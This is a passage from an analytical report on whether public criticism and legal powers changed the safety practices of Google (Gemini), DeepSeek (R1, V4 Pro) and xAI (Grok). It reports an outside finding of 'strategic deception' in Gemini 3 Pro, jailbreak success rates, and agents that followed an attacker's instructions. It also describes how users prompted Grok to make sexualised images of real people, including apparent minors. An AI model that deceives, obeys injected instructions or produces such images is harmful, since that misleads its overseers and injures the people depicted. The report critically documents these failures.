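Google launched its next major release, Gemini 3 Pro, "in preview" on 18 November 2025, less than three months after the letter. The model was immediately available through Search and the Gemini app, which had more than 650 million monthly users. By the reasoning Doshi had given in April, Google could have delayed the safety documents until the preview ended. But the model card and a separate safety report are both dated November 2025, with no day given, which puts their dates at most 12 days after the launch.

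Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) tests the model against the "critical capability levels" in Google DeepMind's safety framework. At these levels, a model could create a heightened risk of severe harm unless the company adds protections. Google also sets lower "alert thresholds" to warn it that a model is getting close. Google concluded that Gemini 3 Pro had reached none of the critical levels but had passed the alert threshold for hacking. The model solved 11 of 12 hard hacking challenges, compared with six for Gemini 2.5 models, but none of 13 newer challenges that simulate a complete attack.

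In the 25-page report, some outside testers found that the model had a "substantial propensity for strategic deception" in certain limited circumstances. Others rated its potential for radiological and nuclear misuse as moderate, the second-lowest grade on a four-point scale. On chemical and biological weapons, testers found that the model could save time for technically trained people but gave untrained people little help and sometimes hindered them.

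Google did not name the organisations behind these findings. It wrote "third party evaluator(s)" throughout, so readers cannot tell whether one organisation or several ran a given test. The report names Panoplia Laboratories, which ran a trial of whether AI helps novices with laboratory work, but that trial used Gemini 2.5 Pro. The report also does not mention UK AISI or give dates for the outside tests. It discloses that the outsiders tested an earlier version of Gemini 3 Pro, which Google considered similar enough to the final one. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) summarises the results in eight pages and names no testers.

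Google named the testers in its launch announcement, *A new era of intelligence with Gemini 3*. Demis Hassabis, to whom the parliamentarians had written, and his colleagues Kavukcuoglu and Pichai (2025) wrote that Google had given early access to "bodies like the UK AISI". They also credited Apollo, Vaultis and Dreadnode with independent assessments. Google had named the same private testers to TIME in August. The announcement was the closest Google came to meeting the third demand, but it does not explain who tested what, how long they had the model, or what the institute found.

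Early access for UK AISI was an improvement on Gemini 2.5 Pro, which the institute received only after release, but it may have been a return to normal rather than a new practice. In *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute*, Isaac and Larter (2025) wrote in December that Google DeepMind had worked with the institute since November 2023 to test Google DeepMind's most capable models. Nolan and Kahn had reported that the institute tested earlier versions of Gemini. If Google usually provided those models before release, Gemini 2.5 Pro was the exception, and Google might have corrected the lapse without the parliamentarians' letter.

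Isaac and Larter were announcing a broader research agreement with the institute, which they presented as part of a wider collaboration with the British government. Google will share models, data and ideas for research on subjects such as how to monitor an AI system's reasoning. The agreement does not commit Google to giving the institute each new model before release.

### Gemini 3.1 Pro

Google disclosed less about its next model. The *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026), dated February, is nine pages long and has a table of results for each category of risk. It does not mention outside testers or UK AISI. Google referred readers to the documents for Gemini 3 Pro for several subjects, including the model's known limitations and its protections.

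A shorter model card is reasonable for an update to an existing model, and Google wrote that it had rerun its full set of tests. But some results had changed in ways that would make outside testing more useful. Google had described Gemini 3 Pro's answers about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons as "accurate and occasionally actionable". It wrote that Gemini 3.1 Pro, in its slower Deep Think mode, could give "highly accurate and actionable information", though still not enough detail at critical stages to reach the danger level. The new model was also better at hacking. Google had reported how many hacking challenges Gemini 3 Pro solved, but it gave no score for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

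The change in testing disclosure therefore did not last until the next model in the series. Outsiders may well have tested Gemini 3.1 Pro, and UK AISI may have had early access, but readers could not tell from the model card. PauseAI had complained about the same kind of omission in April 2025.

Google also fell short of its promise, made in the first Gemini 2.5 Pro model card, to publish reports on dangerous capabilities "at regular cadences". In July 2026, Google DeepMind's frontier safety page listed only one such report, for Gemini 3 Pro. In the meantime, the company had twice revised the framework that those reports measure its models against, in September 2025 and April 2026.

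### Gemini 4

Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September 2026 but at first gave it only to a small group of cybersecurity partners (Mills, 2026, *Google unveils long-awaited Gemini 4*). It opened the model to developers, businesses and consumers on 13 October (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Gemini 4 Argon*). Google DeepMind's *Model cards* gives the same date for the model's card. Google also published a post on its safety work that day (Dragan and Popa, 2026, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*). The card was therefore on time by the parliamentarians' definition of deployment.

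Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) is much longer than the safety report for Gemini 3 Pro, with a table of contents that lists entries beyond page 90. It includes sections on independent outside testing for weapons, hacking and manipulation, and another on work with "other third parties". The headings do not name the testers or mention UK AISI, so they do not show whether Google met the third demand this time.

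By autumn 2026 Google may no longer have been free to decide when UK AISI received its models. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) described reports that the White House had asked the two companies not to give their latest models to the institute until American officials had tested them. A senior US official said this was the policy for "every new frontier model". Google announced Argon less than a week after those reports. It is unclear whether Google received the same request, but if it did, British legislators had little hope of changing the outcome by criticising the company.

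Google followed Argon with an even stronger model, Gemini 4 Carbon. It announced the model on 28 October (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Gemini 4 Carbon*) and opened it to the public on 10 November (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available*). Google DeepMind's list of model cards had no entry for Carbon when the newest card listed was dated 5 November. The public could not yet use the model then, so the missing entry does not show that the card was late.

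### How the three demands fared

| Model | Open to the public | Model card | Longer safety report | Did Google name outside testers? | Did UK AISI have it before release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March 2025 | 16 April 2025, expanded 28 April | Technical report, 17 June 2025 | Only to TIME, in August | No |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November 2025 | November 2025 | November 2025 | In the launch announcement, not in the report | Yes, according to Google |
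| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | February 2026 | None of its own by July 2026 | Not in the card | Not stated in the card |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 13 October 2026 | 13 October 2026 | October 2026 | Unclear | Unclear |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 10 November 2026 | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |

Google met the demand about deployment in practice but not in writing. Although it called Gemini 3 Pro a preview, it wrote in the safety report that the model was "acceptable for deployment" and published the test results at about the time of the launch. Neither the card nor the report defines "deployment", so Google could go back to treating an experimental release as something less than deployment without breaking its published rules.

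The demand for a timetable had a similar result. In spring 2025 Google had a loose schedule of publishing one technical report for each model family after the family became generally available. The parliamentarians objected to this because the public could use a model for months before the report was due. Google has since published its main model cards much closer to launch, but it does not commit to continuing this in the documents for Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro.

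Google did the least to meet the demand for named testers and exact dates. It named three private testers and UK AISI when it launched Gemini 3 Pro, but it gave no dates for their work and named no one in the card for the next model.

On the five-step scale, Google has reached step 3 (publishing documents on time at later releases), and for Gemini 3 Pro it also reached step 4. How much the letter contributed to step 3 is doubtful. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) is dated 1 August, four weeks before the letter, so Google was already publishing separate cards for new versions of its models. The April criticism from journalists and governance experts is at least as likely a cause. New legal duties may also explain some of the later documents.

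The letter is more likely to have prompted Google to include the names in the November announcement. Google had withheld them in its documents from April to June, first gave them to TIME in answer to questions about the letter, and then repeated them at its next major launch. The effect was modest, and the February card suggests that it faded once attention had moved on.

### Disclosure and protection

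Google's documents contain some evidence that the safeguards themselves improved, although none of the three demands concerned them. Nearly all of this evidence comes from the company's own tests. In the Gemini 3 Pro card, Google reported that the model broke the company's content rules in text conversations 10.4 percentage points less often than Gemini 2.5 Pro. The rate for questions about images was 3.1 points higher, though Google judged the additional failures not to be serious. These rules cover hate speech, sexual content and harassment as well as dangerous instructions, so the figures are weak evidence about weapons in particular. Google also wrote that Gemini 3 Pro resisted jailbreaks better than Gemini 2.5 Pro, but it gave no figure and still listed jailbreaks as one of the model's main risks. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the two content scores each moved by less than half a point.

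Google could not at first rule out that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached its critical level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but it concluded after further analysis that the model had not. In September 2025 it adopted a new version of its framework, which puts more weight on the harm a model would probably cause in the real world and less on what the model knows. Under the new version, Gemini 3 Pro did not even reach the alert threshold, although it did better than Deep Think on one set of biology questions and about as well on a test of practical virology.

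The new method is defensible, since a high score on a biology test does not mean that a novice could make a weapon. Google explained the change openly, unlike SpaceXAI when it began calling Grok's knowledge "sub-threshold". Google also kept its weapons safeguards, but it now described them as a precaution, which a company can drop more easily than a protection that its own framework requires.

Google's assessment of its safeguards for Gemini 3 Pro took up two paragraphs and included no results. The Argon report devotes a chapter of about eight pages to the subject, with separate sections on how well the safeguards cover dangerous requests and how well they withstand deliberate attacks. The attack tests cover hacking as well as chemical and biological harm. Earlier Gemini documents had left out this kind of evidence, and the parliamentarians had not asked for it.

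Google's most visible protection for Argon was to delay the public release. *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (AFP, in Digital Journal, 2026) reported that Google was withholding its most powerful model from the public for the time being. For 13 days only selected partners could use it. Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* explains that such early access lets governments, hospitals and telecommunications companies find and fix weaknesses in their systems before attackers have the same tools. In March 2025 Google had released its best model to everyone as an experiment, but 18 months later it held back a much more capable one. The models' growing skill at hacking explains that change better than the parliamentarians' letter about documentation does.

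## DeepSeek and criticism from American rivals and legislators

DeepSeek's American critics had almost no influence over the company, whereas Google's critics had some over Google. DeepSeek is based in Hangzhou and never signed the Seoul commitments. It released its best-known model, R1, in January 2025 as an open-weight model, so anyone can download it and run it without DeepSeek's help. American legislators could restrict R1's use in the United States and chip sales to China, but they could not regulate how a Chinese company tests its models.

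### Amodei's accusation

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, criticised DeepSeek in an interview that Schneider (2025) published in *ChinaTalk* on 5 February. Anthropic tests whether models can produce information about bioweapons that is not on Google and is hard to find in textbooks. Amodei told Schneider that DeepSeek's model "did the worst of basically any model we'd ever tested" and had "absolutely no blocks whatsoever" against producing it. He did not think that current models were "literally dangerous in this way", but said they might be later that year or the next.

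Amodei left out most of what a reader would need to judge the result. He did not say which DeepSeek model Anthropic had tested, how many questions it had asked, or how other models had scored. He also did not say whether Anthropic had used DeepSeek's own service or a downloaded copy, and the two can behave very differently.

In June, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, testified before the House of Representatives' committee on China. According to *Testimony of Jack Clark* (Clark, 2025), Anthropic had asked R1-0528, an update DeepSeek released in May, 24 expert-level questions about biological weapons. It refused four, while two of Anthropic's own Claude 4 models refused 13 and 12.

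The gap is large, but Claude still let about half the questions through. Representative Haley Stevens later wrote to Clark that American models like Claude "consistently refuse those same requests". In his reply in *Questions for the Record*, Clark (2025) repeated the figures without correcting her. He also conceded that the R1 models could not do anything that would create "materially new national security risks". On tests about designing and acquiring pandemic pathogens, R1-0528 scored about 22 out of 100 and Claude Sonnet 4 scored over 80. Weak safeguards matter less on a less capable model, although R1 beat the newest Claude models on the hardest questions of another biological test.

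Amodei doubted that this sort of pressure could work on DeepSeek. He told Schneider that when one Western company sets a good example, the others have a reason to follow, because carelessness invites legislation that can bind them all. He did not think that was possible between the United States and China. He could only advise DeepSeek to take the risks seriously, and he said he would be happy for it to copy Anthropic's safety methods.

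### The House committee's report

The committee on China had already published its own report on DeepSeek on 16 April 2025. The summary of the House Select Committee on the CCP's *DeepSeek Unmasked* (2025) lists four findings:

- DeepSeek sends Americans' data to China through infrastructure connected to a Chinese military company.
- It covertly shapes its answers to suit Communist Party propaganda, "as required by Chinese law".
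- It very probably built its model by unlawful distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another.
- It appears to use Nvidia chips that American companies may not sell to China without a licence.

The first of the four is mostly about espionage, and the last two are about theft and export controls. The second, about censorship, comes closest to a complaint about the model's behaviour. None of the four is about whether DeepSeek's models help people make weapons, so DeepSeek could have built excellent safeguards against catastrophic misuse without answering any of them. The committee's two recommendations were mainly about export controls and preparing for surprises in AI, though the first included a general call to "address risks from PRC AI models".

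In *Moolenaar, Krishnamoorthi Unveil Explosive Report on Chinese AI Firm DeepSeek* (2025), the leaders of the House Select Committee on the CCP announced a formal letter to Nvidia, a company the committee could reach, demanding answers about chip sales. They announced no similar letter to DeepSeek.

### The US government's tests

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the American counterpart of UK AISI, published a much fuller evaluation on 30 September 2025. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, CAISI compared three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with four American ones (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4) on 19 tests, some public and some private.

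When CAISI used a common jailbreaking technique, R1-0528 responded to 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. CAISI also found that agents built on R1-0528 were on average 12 times more likely than those built on leading American models to follow an attacker's instructions while carrying out tasks for a user. R1-0528 was the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, including the newer V3.1.

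CAISI had no product to sell, but it wasn't neutral. President Trump's AI plan had directed it to evaluate Chinese models, and it also reported on their cost, their performance and how often they repeated Communist Party narratives. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, announced the results by saying that "American AI dominates". NIST's summary gives no separate figure for biological or chemical requests, so the evaluation does not directly confirm what Amodei had said.

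Users seem to have cared little about such criticism. By CAISI's count, downloads of DeepSeek's models had risen by nearly 1,000% since January.

### DeepSeek's safety report

On 17 September 2025, eight months after releasing R1, DeepSeek published a peer-reviewed paper about the model in Nature, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*. In its safety statement, DeepSeek rated R1's safety as "moderate" without a filter, about level with OpenAI's older GPT-4o, and "superior" with one. The longer version, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), contains a full safety report.

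The filter runs on DeepSeek's own service and first compares each user's question with a list of keywords. If it finds a match, another DeepSeek model, V3, checks the exchange against eleven rules, and the system decides whether to withdraw the answer. One rule forbids advice on making weapons, drugs and "controlled biochemicals". V3 would not check a dangerous question that contained none of the keywords.

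DeepSeek tested R1 with and without this filter on 1,120 questions of its own, covering 28 kinds of harm in Chinese and English. It then combined questions from the set with jailbreaks from a collection of 2,232. It used GPT-4o to judge the answers.

| System | Unsafe answers, asked directly | Unsafe answers, with a jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 with filter | 8.5% | 4.3% |
| DeepSeek R1 without filter | 25.2% | 85.9% |
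| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 10.7% | 26.2% |
| OpenAI o1 | 9.0% | 12.1% |
| GPT-4o | 22.0% | 30.4% |

With the filter, R1 did about as well as the American models on direct questions and better than all of them on jailbreaks, mostly because the system rejected 87% of the jailbreak attempts outright. Without it, R1 gave unsafe answers to most of them. This difference probably explains why CAISI's result looks so much worse than DeepSeek's headline claim. DeepSeek's filter does not come with the downloadable models, and CAISI ran downloaded copies, according to *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025).

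DeepSeek's description is also more favourable in places than its data warrant. The company wrote that R1 handled questions about illegal behaviour "exceptionally well", but without the filter 28.9% of R1's answers to these questions were unsafe, compared with 22.5% for GPT-4o.

The safety report does not answer Amodei's complaint. DeepSeek's categories include terrorism, drugs and cybercrime, and some of its questions may have touched on weapons, but the report gives no result for biological or chemical misuse. It also does not measure how much R1 could help someone trying to make such a weapon, which American developers try to measure in their tests of dangerous capabilities.

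DeepSeek had not published a safety framework either. Clark wrote on 10 September 2025 that it had none, and METR's list that December did not include one from the company. It is unclear whether DeepSeek has adopted one since.

### What prompted the report

American criticism could have influenced DeepSeek's safety report. DeepSeek took some of the report's scores from a public leaderboard in April 2025, so it was still working on the report two months after Amodei's interview. It could not have been responding to CAISI, which published its results 13 days after the Nature paper.

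Peer review is a better explanation. DeepSeek added details about R1's safety in response to the reviewers' comments, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. The company had to satisfy the reviewers to get the paper into Nature, but it didn't have to satisfy Amodei. Some reviewers may have read the American criticism, and it could have reached DeepSeek through them.

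DeepSeek used the review to answer one American accusation, that of copying. Its researchers told the reviewers that R1 had not learned from reasoning examples generated by OpenAI's models. One reviewer, Lewis Tunstall of the AI company Hugging Face, said he could not be completely sure, but that other laboratories' attempts to reproduce the work suggested DeepSeek hadn't needed to copy.

Chinese regulations probably explain much of the filter. The filter's second rule requires answers to comply with "relevant local policies, laws, and regulations", and others forbid content that might cause "extreme social division" or teach people to get around network restrictions. Anthropic had not asked for these restrictions, and the House committee blamed Chinese law for DeepSeek's censorship. A company that already needs a filter for political content can easily add a line about weapons. However,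 DeepSeek did not say when it introduced the filter, and it is unclear whether any pledge within the Chinese AI industry also played a part.

### Were the critics self-interested?

Anthropic sells a competing product, and its leaders wanted the American government to limit DeepSeek's access to chips. Just before the interview, Amodei had published an essay calling for stronger export controls. He told Schneider that the government should also ban sales to China of the H20, a chip that was still legal to export. In his written answers, Clark urged Congress to keep DeepSeek from the infrastructure it needs "to surpass U.S. AI developers". He also promoted the versions of Claude that Anthropic makes for American intelligence agencies.

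Chinese commentators noticed Amodei's conflict of interest. ChinaTalk's *China on Dario, DeepSeeking Truth, Ali + DeepSeek* translates one post that warns against people who use AI safety "as a shield to enforce technological hegemony" and another that accuses Amodei of double standards. OpenAI had a similar conflict of interest. The House committee cited its testimony when accusing DeepSeek of distillation, according to Claims Journal (2025).

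In Amodei's defence, he had a safety argument for the controls. He thought that with a two-year American lead, companies could use perhaps six months of it to make their models safe, whereas in a close race neither country could risk slowing down. He and Clark also both said that DeepSeek's models were not yet dangerous, which suggests that they weren't trying to frighten customers away.

The bigger problem was that the critics gave DeepSeek no reason to comply. Amodei wanted to keep the United States ahead of China whatever DeepSeek did about safeguards, so adding them would not have gotten the company access to chips. Barak and Marks, by contrast, had asked xAI to take steps that would at least have answered their criticism.

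### Can outsiders check the results?

The best reply to the charge of bias is that R1 is public, so sceptics can test it themselves. But nobody outside Anthropic can check its exact figures, because the company has not published the 24 questions. Clark argued that such tests should stay private so that developers cannot train their models to pass them. That is sensible, but it means readers have to trust Anthropic about how it chose the questions and what counted as a refusal.

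Others have confirmed the broader claim that R1's own safeguards are weak. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) found that the model gave harmful responses to a substantial share of unsafe requests and seemed much less safe than V3, the DeepSeek model that shares its base. CAISI's 94% is also close to the 85.9% that DeepSeek itself measured on its unfiltered model, so the claim does not depend on what DeepSeek's rivals say.

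DeepSeek's figures do not support Amodei's "worst" as a general verdict on R1. Without filters, R1 did only slightly worse than GPT-4o on direct questions about all kinds of harm. But Amodei was speaking about bioweapons, and the only figures for R1 on that subject come from Anthropic.

### DeepSeek V4 Pro

In April 2026 CAISI evaluated V4 Pro, a new open-weight DeepSeek model. CAISI (2026) found that it performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier. This time CAISI reported only on capability and cost, so there is no official figure to compare with the 94%.

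The research organisation FAR.AI tested V4 Pro's safeguards. *Security Stress Test* reports that the model refused every direct harmful request, including those about biological and chemical weapons, but that deliberate attacks overcame almost all of these refusals. Its refusal of direct requests suggests an improvement on R1-0528, which had refused only 4 of Anthropic's 24 questions. But FAR.AI used different questions, and Anthropic's may have been harder to recognise as dangerous.

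DeepSeek had therefore reached step 2 on the five-step scale with its late safety report on R1. There are signs of stronger safeguards (step 5) against direct harmful requests, but not against deliberate attacks on the model. It is unclear whether the company published safety results with V4 Pro, which step 3 requires.

### Could DeepSeek have done what the critics wanted?

xAI could add filters to Grok 4 for every customer at once. DeepSeek cannot do this for copies of its models that other people run. By September 2025 users had downloaded R1 10.9 million times from Hugging Face's website alone. DeepSeek advised developers who offer R1 to the public to add a filter like its own, but someone who wants help with a weapon can simply run the model without one.

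The downloaded model includes the refusals DeepSeek trained into it, but a user can remove them. DeepSeek acknowledged in Nature that further training by users "could compromise inherent safety protections". The same is true of any open-weight model, including OpenAI's gpt-oss. If the critics wanted safeguards that would stop a skilled and determined user, DeepSeek could not have provided them and still released the weights. Amodei did not ask DeepSeek to stop releasing weights, and told Schneider that open-weight models were fine "up to some certain scale".

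DeepSeek could still have met more modest demands. Better refusals would stop people who lack the skill or patience to remove them, and FAR.AI's results suggest that V4 Pro now has some. DeepSeek could also leave the most hazardous biology out of its training data, which would be harder for users to undo than refusals. Above all, it could test for dangerous biological and chemical capabilities before each release and publish the results. Testing matters more for DeepSeek than for xAI or Google because an open-weight developer cannot withdraw a model that turns out to be dangerous.

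## Grok's sexualised images and regulators with legal powers

American legislators could do little about how DeepSeek tests its models. xAI faced critics with more power in January 2026, after users of X had Grok make huge numbers of sexualised images of real people. Within weeks, cases were open at regulators that could fine the company, seek to block its services or take it to court. The case gives some idea of what legal powers add to public criticism, although the harm was not catastrophic misuse.

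On X, a user could reply to someone's photograph with a request such as "put her in a bikini", and Grok's account would post the altered picture publicly. Users could also make sexualised images with X's image-editing button or on xAI's separate Grok app and website. Journalists had reported such requests in May 2025. xAI gave all users image generation and editing that December, according to Virginia's later lawsuit, as described in *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images* (Rankin, 2026). On 2 January, Reuters counted 102 attempts in ten minutes to put women in bikinis.

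### Where the three million figure comes from

The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British non-profit, produced the estimate that Virginia cites. It randomly sampled 20,000 of the roughly 4.6 million images that Grok made on X between 29 December and 8 January. Using AI, CCDH classified 12,995 of them as sexualised, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. That is 65% of the sample, which implies about three million sexualised images in eleven days. The sample also included 101 sexualised images of children, which implies about 23,000 in total.

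The figure for children is based on a small count, so chance alone could put the true number anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000. CCDH also had to judge ages from appearance. Some later accounts overstate the estimate's certainty. For example, *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) refers to "at least" 23,000 images of child sexual abuse material. CCDH had estimated how many sexualised images appeared to show children, and some of those may not meet a legal definition of abuse material. The three million figure is also not a count of victims, since one person could appear in many images and some images may have shown people who consented or did not exist.

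The New York Times separately estimated that Grok had posted at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days. According to a copy of its article in the records of the U.S. House of Representatives (2026), one AI model identified pictures of women among 525,000 images that Grok posted in the first week of January, another classified them as sexual or not, and people checked a selection. The two estimates agree fairly well, given that the newspaper counted only images of women and covered two fewer days.

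Outsiders could make these counts because Grok's account posted its pictures in public. They knew much less about the separate app and website. Wired reported on 7 January that AI Forensics, a Paris non-profit, had examined 800 items recovered from them and found that almost 10% showed realistic, very young-looking people in sexual activity. Those items may not have been typical, but they were far more graphic than most of what people saw on X.

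### Condemnation and the first legal steps

French ministers called the content "manifestly illegal" on 2 January and reported it to prosecutors. The same day, Musk posted that he couldn't stop laughing at a Grok picture of a toaster in a bikini. On 5 January Ofcom, the British communications regulator, gave X four days to explain how it was protecting users, according to Computer Weekly's *Ofcom begins investigation of explicit image generation on Grok*. On 9 January the British prime minister, Keir Starmer, called the images "disgraceful" and said he had asked for "all options to be on the table", including a ban on X. Musk replied that the government wanted "any excuse for censorship".

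Governments then began to act:

- **National blocks.** Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January, Malaysia on 11 January and the Philippines on 16 January.
- **Britain.** Ofcom opened a formal investigation on 12 January. The government said the same day that it would bring into force a law against creating such images.
- **United States.** California's attorney general began an investigation on 14 January. On 23 January, 35 state attorneys general called on xAI to stop Grok from making sexual deepfakes. Three Democratic senators asked Apple and Google to remove X and Grok from their app stores.
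- **European Union.** The European Commission ordered X to keep its internal records on Grok until at least the end of the year, according to Brussels Signal's *EC opens formal investigation into Musk’s Grok after sexualised pics go viral* (2026). It opened a formal investigation on 26 January.

X at first put the responsibility on users. When the BBC asked about Ofcom's investigation, X pointed to an earlier warning that people who used Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as people who uploaded it (Cress and McMahon, 2026, *Ofcom investigates Elon Musk's X over Grok AI sexual deepfakes*). On 14 January Musk said he knew of "literally zero" naked underage images made by Grok. His denial covered only naked images, whereas CCDH had counted sexualised images of any kind.

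### What the companies changed

| Date in 2026 | Change | Demand or legal step just before | What users could still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 January | Grok's account on X stopped posting images for users who did not pay | Ofcom's deadline, the same day | Anyone could use X's edit button or the separate Grok app and website |
| 14 January | X said Grok would no longer put real people in revealing clothing, with restrictions by country | Blocks in Indonesia and Malaysia, then Ofcom's investigation | Some users of X, and users of the separate app and website, could still make the images |
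| 21 January | xAI promised the Philippines that it would remove certain tools | The Philippines' block on 16 January | Unclear |
| By 19 March | xAI limited image generation on the separate app and website to paying users | A lawsuit by three Tennessee teenagers on 16 March | Paying users kept the feature |
| By 14 October | X stopped unverified accounts from getting past age checks on pornography | Ofcom had told X about the fault | Not applicable |

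Limiting the tool to paying users was a weak safeguard. It probably reduced the number of images, and payment makes users easier to trace. But Grok's account showed a link to "subscribe to unlock these features" to people who asked for a picture, so the company was selling access to the tool that had caused the complaints.

Image generation is expensive, and xAI may have made the March change to gain subscribers rather than in response to the lawsuit filed three days earlier.

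### How much the legal powers contributed

The timing of the first two changes closely matches the legal timetable. However, xAI added its first weapons filters to Grok 4 within about five days of a user's tests in July 2025, when no regulator was involved. In January 2026 the public outcry and the legal steps came at the same time, so the speed of xAI's response alone cannot show which of them prompted it.

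The restrictions by country are better evidence. X said that Grok would stop "undressing" real people in places where this was illegal, according to IT Brief UK's *Ofcom probes X over Grok deepfake sexual imagery risk* (2026). A company worried only about its reputation would have had little reason to limit the change to those places, because the pictures looked just as bad wherever users made them. The law therefore probably determined at least part of what X restricted.

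X also responded differently to British and Japanese authorities. It replied to Ofcom, which can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. Japan's government summoned X's local representatives on 9 January and gave them written questions, but a minister said a week later that X had not replied. Japan's AI law has no explicit penalties. This comparison covers only two countries, and X may have regarded its 14 January announcement as an answer to everyone.

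The national blocks gave the company a reason to comply. The Philippines lifted its block after five days, once xAI promised to remove the tools. Malaysia restored access after twelve days, when X said it had added protections, and Indonesia followed on 1 February. These governments got commitments quickly, though it is unclear how carefully they checked them.

Legal powers did not always bring cooperation. French investigators searched X's Paris offices on 3 February and summoned Musk to a hearing on 20 April, but he did not appear.

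### What later tests found

On 9 January The Verge pointed out that free users could still alter pictures with X's edit button. According to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*, the separate Grok app continued to undress real people after the broader announcement on 14 January. CBS News found on 26 January that both X and the Grok app still allowed users to do this. In June Wired reported that Grok was still hosting sexualised deepfakes of famous women.

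X was also slow to remove what Grok had already posted. On 15 January, 29% of the sexualised images of children in CCDH's sample were still on X, according to SW Londoner's *Concerns rise over online harm after data reveals scale of sexualised images*. That is about 29 pictures, but outside researchers had been able to find them.

xAI's restrictions therefore made some misuse harder but did not prevent all of it. This is a limited form of step 5 on the five-step scale, stronger safeguards as measured by outsiders. The size of the improvement is unknown because these later tests checked whether people could still make the images, not how many they made. A journalist could still have managed to make one even if the total had fallen by 95%.

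### Investigations that outlasted the headlines

Ofcom, the British regulator, could investigate images that people shared on X but not the creation of illegal images on the separate Grok service, where Wired had reported the most graphic material. In an update on 3 February, Ofcom (2026) explained that the Online Safety Act mainly covers search services, pornography and services where users share material with each other. Three days later, creating or requesting such an image became an offence in Britain, but that law targets the person making the request.

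Ofcom still learned things that outsiders could not. It sent X legally binding demands for information and announced in February that its staff would test X and Grok with their own accounts and devices, as Digital Policy Alert records. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) reports that the evidence revealed the fault in X's age checks. The fault was not directly related to the press reports about Grok, and X corrected it immediately. This is the clearest example in the episode of a regulator causing a change, because Ofcom raised the fault with X before describing it in public.

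Ofcom had issued no provisional findings on the main question by 14 October, nine months after it began investigating. That day it narrowed the case to X's duties on illegal content, partly because X had fixed the age checks. It gave no results from its tests of Grok.

Blocking X would be difficult too. *Online Safety Act* (Griffiths, 2026), a letter from Ofcom's head of online safety to a House of Lords committee, explains that the regulator can begin the court process for a block only while a service is still breaking its duties. A company can therefore avoid a block by complying once the threat becomes serious, and might relax afterwards. Griffiths suggests that Parliament could let Ofcom order urgent temporary measures itself, because going through a court is slow.

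The European Commission's case was also still open in early December. It falls under the Digital Services Act, which requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce the risks of their services. The Commission is examining whether X should have sent it a risk assessment before adding Grok's features, according to the Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026). Vergnolle found that the three annual risk reports X produced, as the law required, never mentioned Grok, and that one rated the spread of child abuse material a "low risk item".

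Vergnolle also cites reporting that Grok's safety team had only two or three people for most of 2025. If so, the criticism from Barak and Marks that July probably had little effect on the team's size.

Other regulators were quicker. Canada's privacy commissioner concluded in June that Grok's image features had broken Canadian privacy law.

### The lawsuits of November and December 2026

On 23 November 2026 Virginia and Oregon sued several Musk companies under their consumer protection laws. The defendants include SpaceX and xAI, which now trades as SpaceXSI, short for SpaceX Super Intelligence. Virginia's attorney general, Jay Jones, alleged that the company had "stripped out industry-standard safeguards" to win users for a "lagging product". He wrote that its weak safeguards were "not a failure but a feature". Barak and Marks had also compared xAI with its competitors, but Jones used the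 comparison to argue that the company had broken the law.

SpaceXSI replied that sexual content involving minors was "abhorrent" and that such content and non-consensual explicit images had no place on X or in Grok. Rankin quotes the company as saying that it acted promptly when "bad actors" found ways to misuse the tool, and that it pursues such users through their accounts and the police. This response is hard to reconcile with January's events, when ordinary users got the images with a short public request.

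New Mexico followed on 1 December with an 83-page complaint that also names Musk personally. It alleges that Grok made dozens of sexualised images of New Mexicans, including real children, and that on X it would do so "no matter how young that individual is" (quoted in MadRobot, *New Mexico sues Elon Musk and xAI over Grok child abuse images*, 2026). The state also says that employees, testers and users had warned the company, and that managers dismissed or ignored them (Faisal, *New Mexico Sues Elon Musk and xAI Over Grok Images of Children*, 2026). If a court agrees, it will have found that private warnings from inside the company failed before public and legal pressure produced some change. The state's announcement gives no dates for the warnings.

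New Mexico is seeking $5,000 for each wilful violation, the defendants' profits, and a permanent order against deceptive and unfair practices, according to Bot Mutiny's *New Mexico Sues Musk and xAI Over Grok* (2026). If the court counted each image of a New Mexican as one violation, the penalties would total less than a million dollars, a trivial sum for a company with revenue of $3.2 billion in 2025. A court could count violations differently, and an order to change the product could cost much more.

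### The EU ban on nudification

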